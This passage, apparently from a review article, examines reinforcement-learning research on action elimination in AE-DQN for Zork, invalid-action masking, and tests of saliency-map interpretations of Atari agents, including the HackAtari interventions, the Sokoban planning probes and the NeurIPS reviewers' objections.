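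All the Zork experiments also use a β set by hand, with β = 0.5 and ℓ = 0.6. The theory gives a formula for β. Without noise, β equals λS², where S is an upper limit on the length of the true weight vector, so choosing 0.5 amounts to guessing the length of an unknown vector. In the worked example, β = 0.5 would reduce the number of rejections needed from 10 to 7. With noise, β also grows with the number of features. For a vector of 300 features with length 1, λ = 1, S = 1, 1,000 steps, δ = 0.05 and the largest noise level the paper allows, the paper's simplified formula gives a β of about 3,000. With a β that large, the agent would eliminate very few actions in Zork. The theory therefore explains why the method can work, but it gives no limit on how often AE-DQN wrongly eliminates a valid action.

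Mannor's group returned to the problem of changing features in work on neural-linear bandits, which apply a linear bandit to the last-layer activations of a network that is still training. The simplest solution is to store all past data and recompute their features after each round of training. An agent with limited memory loses the evidence from examples it discards, so it becomes uncertain again about actions it had already explored, a form of catastrophic forgetting. AE-DQN faces the same problem once its replay memory is full.

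In *Neural Linear Bandits*, Zahavy and Mannor (2019) proposed a remedy called likelihood matching. When the features change, the algorithm looks for a new starting matrix that gives the stored examples the same uncertainty as before:

x_newᵀ V_new⁻¹ x_new = x_oldᵀ V_old⁻¹ x_old

The old matrix also contains information about discarded examples, and some of it carries over. The algorithm starts from the network's last-layer weights for the average prediction. The paper guarantees an exact match only if the reward is exactly linear in every set of features the network produces and the relevant matrices are invertible, and it acknowledges that these conditions may be unrealistic.

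In *Online Limited Memory Neural-Linear Bandits with Likelihood Matching*, Nabati, Zahavy and Mannor (2021) reduced the method's computation enough to run it at every training step. They tested it on 11 data sets with a memory of 100 examples per action, scoring random choice as 0 and the best result on each data set as 1. Likelihood matching averaged 0.917, compared with 0.914 for unlimited memory and 0.588 for limited memory without matching. The one clear failure was on an epilepsy data set, where likelihood matching scored 0.684 and unlimited memory scored 1.

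These results make periodic refitting look more workable, but they don't extend Proposition 1 to AE-DQN. In the tests, each choice earned an immediate reward and had no effect on what came next. The algorithm also searched for the best action, so a wrong estimate reduced its reward but did not permanently remove an action.

### Penalties and masks

A simpler way to discourage useless actions is to subtract a penalty from the reward. Zahavy and colleagues argued that penalties are hard to tune, can slow learning and do not stop the agent from trying useless actions. Another option is a mask, a list of valid actions that the environment supplies before each choice. The agent does not have to learn a mask, but in Zork a player finds out that a command is useless only after typing it.

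Most research on masks concerns policy gradient methods, which adjust the probability of each action directly instead of estimating Q-values. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) showed that setting the probability of invalid actions to zero still yields a correct gradient. Masking continued to work well as the number of invalid actions grew, but penalizing invalid actions did not, and penalized agents sometimes struggled to find even their first reward.

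Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) proposed an explanation for the trouble with unmasked training in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*. An agent in a dungeon may try "descend" in hundreds of places without a staircase, and each failure lowers the weights for that action. Because all states share these weights, "descend" also becomes less likely at a staircase the agent has not reached yet. The authors proved that, if the features are fixed and the staircase's features overlap with those of the places already visited, the probability of the action at the staircase is at most

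e⁻ᴷ / n

where n is the number of actions and K grows with every update. In the dungeon game Craftax, which has 43 actions, the probability of descending at a staircase fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. The agents did eventually recover. With the best of the three network designs, unmasked agents reached a final score of 43.9 and masked agents 45.6, so suppression mainly cost training time.

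The theorem doesn't cover Q-learning, but the elimination network in AE-DQN could make a similar mistake. If the game has rejected a command in many rooms, the network may predict that the game will reject it in a new room too. The confidence width prevents the agent from eliminating the command as long as the new room's features are different enough, as in the example with a dot product of 0.9. If the network gives the new room nearly the same features as the earlier rooms, the agent can eliminate a necessary command without trying it there.

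Agents trained with a mask can come to depend on it. When Zabounidis and colleagues removed the mask after training, their agents' score in Craftax fell from 45.6 to −0.9. Huang and Ontañón had found that their agents still behaved usefully without the mask, so the damage probably depends on the game and the training. In their 2026 paper, Zabounidis and colleagues attribute the fall to features that barely distinguish states where an action is valid from states where it is not, because a masked agent doesn't need to tell them apart. Also training the network to predict which actions are valid raised the score without the true mask to 43.2, about the level of an agent trained without a mask. This supports the idea behind the elimination network, although the Craftax network learned from correct labels for all actions in each state, while AE-DQN gets feedback only on the action it takes.

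In *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026) studied how an agent can learn the mask itself. They criticised penalties for mixing a noisy reward with the fixed fact of whether an action is allowed. In their model, each attempt reveals the exact value of a score that is linear in d known features, and the action is valid if the score is positive. Every informative attempt settles one of the d unknown weights, so a sensible agent makes at most d mistakes in the whole game, however many states there are. In the worked example above, such an agent would rule out the command after one rejection instead of 10, because it would know the signal has no noise.

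They also proved that, under certain conditions, the effort of learning the mask simply adds to the effort of learning the rewards and transitions. This resembles the separation in Proposition 1, but here the agent can also plan when to test a doubtful action. In one of their examples, an optimistic agent keeps trying unknown actions at the start, where each mistake ends the game and forfeits nearly all the reward. A better agent collects most of the reward along a safe route, then tests the doubtful action at the end. AE-DQN does not plan its tests and explores at random among the admissible actions.

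These results would be hard to apply to Zork. The parser returns only a yes or no, and a DQN has to learn its features during training. AE-DQN also keeps 300 separate weights for each action, so with 1,000 commands d would be 300,000, and a limit of 300,000 mistakes would offer little protection.

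## Controlled experiments: altered Atari games and the text game Zork

Researchers can test whether an agent relies on some feature of a game by changing that feature and watching how the agent plays. Zahavy and colleagues did not test their interpretations of Atari agents this way, but other groups later carried out such interventions on similar agents. Mannor's group ran its own experiments on action elimination, comparing agents that learned the same tasks with and without it.

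### Claims based on saliency maps

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that relied on saliency maps. Only three came with a further experiment.

Two of the 46 claims are from the 2016 Atari paper. One is that the Seaquest network noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues cited this as an example of an unfalsifiable claim, since it is unclear what observation would show that a network had not misunderstood something. A testable version would be that the agent shoots at divers as often as at enemies in the same position, which an experimenter could check by swapping one for the other. The other claim, that the Breakout network relies on the displayed score, is already testable.

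The researchers ran their own tests in Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which an experimenter can set details such as the position of every brick. Their agents had the same convolutional design as a DQN but learned by A2C, a policy gradient method, so the results are only indirect evidence about the 2016 networks.

In one Breakout frame, the tunnel through the bricks was highly salient, which suggests that the agent aims at tunnels. If so, a tunnel should be equally salient wherever it is. When the researchers shifted the wall sideways, the tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Mirroring the whole scene, including the ball and the paddle, also changed the saliency pattern. The tunnel's saliency therefore depended on its position. The test didn't measure where the agent sent the ball, so the agent might still aim at a tunnel in a new position.

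The score experiment used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways:

- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps
- fixing it at one value for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and lowering it at every step

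All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected in the first 1,000 steps, usually because it died early. But the score remained about as salient as before, so the maps were little help in predicting which changes would hurt the agent's play. For one of the three kinds of saliency map in the study, the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. Atrey and colleagues described all but one of these correlations as insignificant, but by the p-values they reported, three of the four are significant. Even the strongest correlation is weak, accounting for only about 7% of the variation.

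The Amidar result shows that an Atari agent's play can depend on the displayed score. This makes the 2016 suspicion about Breakout more plausible, but doesn't confirm it for a DQN in that game.

The researchers also moved enemies in Amidar closer to the player or further away, and the saliency did not measurably change. They ran this test because, while watching the maps, they had thought that close enemies were more salient than distant ones.

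### An extra pellet and a new maze

Two of the three tested claims in the survey come from Annasamy and Sycara's *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks* (2018). They trained a modified DQN that compares each state with 20 learned reference points per action. Each reference point stands for a particular expected return. They then turned the reference points back into images. For Ms Pacman, these images contained yellow blobs in different places for different actions, which suggested that the agent had memorised what to do at each position.

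The images were weak evidence on their own. Actions chosen by comparing the screen with the images matched the agent's choice at most 31% of the time, against about 11% for random choice. Annasamy and Sycara therefore placed an extra pellet next to a path that the agent had followed in training. The agent ignored the pellet and kept to its usual path. In Space Invaders, the agent had learned to clear a triangular formation by shooting from the far left. When the researchers turned the triangle upside down, it again shot from the left and failed to clear the ships.

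Both results fit the 2016 interpretation that the Pacman agent follows a policy based on location. But they are hand-made examples, and the paper doesn't report how often the agent fails this way.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on a larger scale. Their software, HackAtari, can recolour objects, remove enemies or replace a maze by overwriting parts of a game's memory as it runs. They took DQNs and other agents trained only on the original games and tested them on altered versions. They also recruited people to play 15 of the games and analysed the results of 128 players. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15.

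The results for the games closest to those in the 2016 paper were:

| Game and change | DQN, original | DQN, altered | People, original | People, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, red paddle and ball | 123 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 5,916 | 268 | 2,626 | 12,192 |
| Ms Pacman, different maze | 4,232 | 602 | 997 | 674 |

A DQN receives the game in greyscale, so making the paddle and ball red in Breakout changed only their brightness in its input. Its score still fell almost to a random player's score of 1. Making all the bricks red did not hurt its score. An agent that received simple masks of the objects instead of the full image scored 259 before the paddle and ball changed colour and 256 after, so the change did not make the game itself harder.

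Removing the enemies from Seaquest makes the game safer but leaves nothing to shoot, so a player has to earn points by rescuing divers. People did this very well, while the DQN scored almost nothing. One would expect this from the 2016 maps, where the value estimates followed the number of enemies and did not rise when a diver was on board.

People also found Ms Pacman harder in the new maze. Measured as points above a random player's score, their scores fell by about 37% and the DQN's by about 90%. The DQN had scored four times as much as people in the original maze but did slightly worse than them in the new one, which is consistent with it having memorised routes.

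Blüml and colleagues also changed Pong, where the computer opponent's paddle normally follows the ball. Earlier work had found that agents use the opponent's paddle to judge where the ball is. In the altered version, the opponent stands still after returning the ball. The DQN's score fell from 19 to −15, on a scale from −21 to 21, while people improved from −15 to −12. A saliency map of the original game would not have revealed this weakness, because it highlights the ball as well as both paddles.

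The comparison with people was uneven because they could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the altered game, while the agents' weights were fixed. People also always played the altered version last, when they had had the most practice. Each game had only eight or nine human players on average, and their scores varied widely. These problems don't affect the drops in the DQN's own scores.

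### What a test of an internal plan looks like

None of these experiments tests the 2017 claim that a DQN learns an internal model of its game. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested a similar claim about an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Like a DQN, this agent is "model-free", meaning it learns without being given a model of the game.

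The researchers first trained probes, simple programs that try to read a particular concept from a network's activations, to look for concepts useful in planning. They then studied how plans form in the activations. Finally, they changed the activations and found that the agent's behaviour changed too, so the agent was using the plans that the probes had found.

The work on the SAMDP, which only summarises recorded games, had no such last step. The Sokoban agent's plans also appeared at the same stage of training as its ability to play better with extra computing time, which is another sign of planning. This agent, called DRC, has a different design from a DQN, so the results show that model-free training can produce planning, but not that it did so in the Atari networks.

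### Elimination in a grid world

Zahavy and colleagues first tested action elimination in a small artificial world, where they could control the number of useless actions and the quality of the elimination signal. The agent starts at the centre of a 30 × 30 grid with nine rooms and has to reach the upper-left corner within 150 steps. It loses 1 point for each step.

Each square of the grid belongs to one of 10 categories, assigned at random, and each category has its own four actions for moving up, down, left and right. The agent therefore has 40 actions, four of which suit the square it is on. A suitable action works as intended with probability 0.75 and an unsuitable one with probability 0.5. The elimination signal is 1 for an unsuitable action and 0 for a suitable one.

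Both agents in the comparison kept a table of Q-values, with up to 36,000 entries for 900 squares and 40 actions. One learned by ordinary Q-learning. The other also recorded the average elimination signal for each action in each square, and dropped the action once this average exceeded 0.5 by more than a margin meant to shrink as the agent tried the action more often. The formula printed in the paper appears to be missing a logarithm, because the margin it gives is always above 1, so the agent would never drop an action.

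The agent with elimination learned much faster, and its advantage grew with the number of categories and the size of the grid. On a small grid, even random moves soon reach the goal, so wasting moves on unsuitable actions matters less.

The authors then made the signal unreliable. For unsuitable actions, they lowered the probability of a 1 from 100% to as little as 60%, and for suitable actions they raised it from 0 to as much as 40%. Elimination kept its advantage until the signal was almost completely random. This is encouraging for real applications, where feedback is rarely perfect. However, the errors in the experiment were independent from one attempt to the next, so they averaged out. If the signal consistently marked a suitable action as unsuitable in one place, the agent would still drop that action there.

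In another variation, suitable actions worked 90% of the time and unsuitable ones 10%. Elimination helped less here, because the agent could tell from the rewards alone which actions were poor.

### Elimination in Zork

In Zork, the player explores an underground world and earns up to 350 points for solving puzzles and bringing twenty treasures back to a trophy case. Zahavy and colleagues used the game's rejections of typed commands as the elimination signal.

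The Zork experiments started with two short quests from the game. The agent earned 100 points for completing a quest and lost 1 point for each step. In the Egg Quest, it had to find a jewelled egg in a tree and open it, which took at least six steps. It chose from nine useful actions and either 200 or 300 commands to take objects, most of them irrelevant. With 200 such commands, AE-DQN and an ordinary DQN both solved the quest well. With 300, both solved it when games were limited to 200 steps, but AE-DQN learned considerably faster when the limit was 100.

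The Troll Quest takes at least 11 steps. The agent has to get into the house, pick up a lantern and light it, uncover a hidden entrance and find the troll. It chooses from 215 actions, 15 necessary ones and 200 commands to take objects. Another agent, trained for comparison, had only 35 actions, the 15 necessary ones and 20 relevant "take" commands. AE-DQN clearly outperformed the ordinary DQN and did about as well as the agent with the short list. This is the paper's best evidence for elimination, because AE-DQN recovered most of the benefit that a perfect list of actions would have provided.

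The full game was much harder. The agents trained for a million steps, in 5,000 games of 200 steps each, with only the game's own points as reward. The authors compared AE-DQN with two earlier systems from 2017:

| System | Actions | Score out of 350 |
|---|---|---|
| Kostka and colleagues | about 150 | 13.5 |
| AE-DQN, short list | 131 | 39 |
| Fulda and colleagues | about 500 | 8.8 |
| AE-DQN, long list | 1,227 | 16 |

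Training for another million steps raised the score with the short list to 44 and left the other at 16.

Both lists gave the agent outside help. The short list's 131 actions came from a walkthrough, a guide to solving the game, so the agent only had to learn when to use the commands, not which ones matter. The long list combined 19 verbs with 62 objects and added 49 other commands needed to finish the game. Even so, AE-DQN earned only 11% of the available points with the short list and under 5% with the long one.

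These scores also look higher because the authors trained each agent five times from different random starting points, then averaged the highest scores the five runs reached at any time. The comparison with the 2017 systems is fair only if their authors calculated scores in the same way. The learning curves for the full game compare AE-DQN directly with an ordinary DQN, and they show that AE-DQN learned faster and earned more reward.

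Five runs are also few for methods that depend so much on chance. The error bars show the standard deviation divided by 3, while the usual standard error for five runs divides it by √5, or about 2.24. The bars are therefore about a quarter shorter than standard error bars would be.

### What the reviewers questioned

The three NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Zahavy and colleagues liked the idea but raised several objections to the evidence. One called the evaluation thin because it covered only three Zork tasks, and elimination greatly changed the final result in only one of them, the Troll Quest. This reviewer asked for longer training and for applications other than Zork. The published version includes the runs of two million steps and the grid world. None of the reviews mentions either, and Zahavy and colleagues may have added them in response. The published version still tests no realistic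 application outside Zork.

Another reviewer pointed out that an elimination signal is hard to obtain in most environments, and that the submission did not make clear where the signal in Zork came from. In the published version, Zahavy and colleagues explain that it comes from the game rejecting an action. For other settings, they suggest two approaches that they did not test. Designers could write rules for some states and train the elimination network to extend them to others, or people could demonstrate what not to do.

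The remaining reviewer recommended penalizing the ordinary DQN for useless actions, which would have made the results much easier to interpret. In all the published comparisons, AE-DQN receives the elimination signal and the ordinary agent does not. AE-DQN's advantage could therefore come from the additional information, from the way it uses that information, or from both. A DQN that lost a point for every rejected command would have had the same information. The published version argues against penalties but does not test one. Huang and Ontañón's later comparison of masks and penalties supports the argument, but their agents used policy gradients and received correct masks from the game.

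Later researchers could often avoid learning the signal in text games. Jericho, a toolkit Microsoft researchers released in 2019, can list valid commands for games such as Zork by trying candidates and checking which ones change the state of the game.
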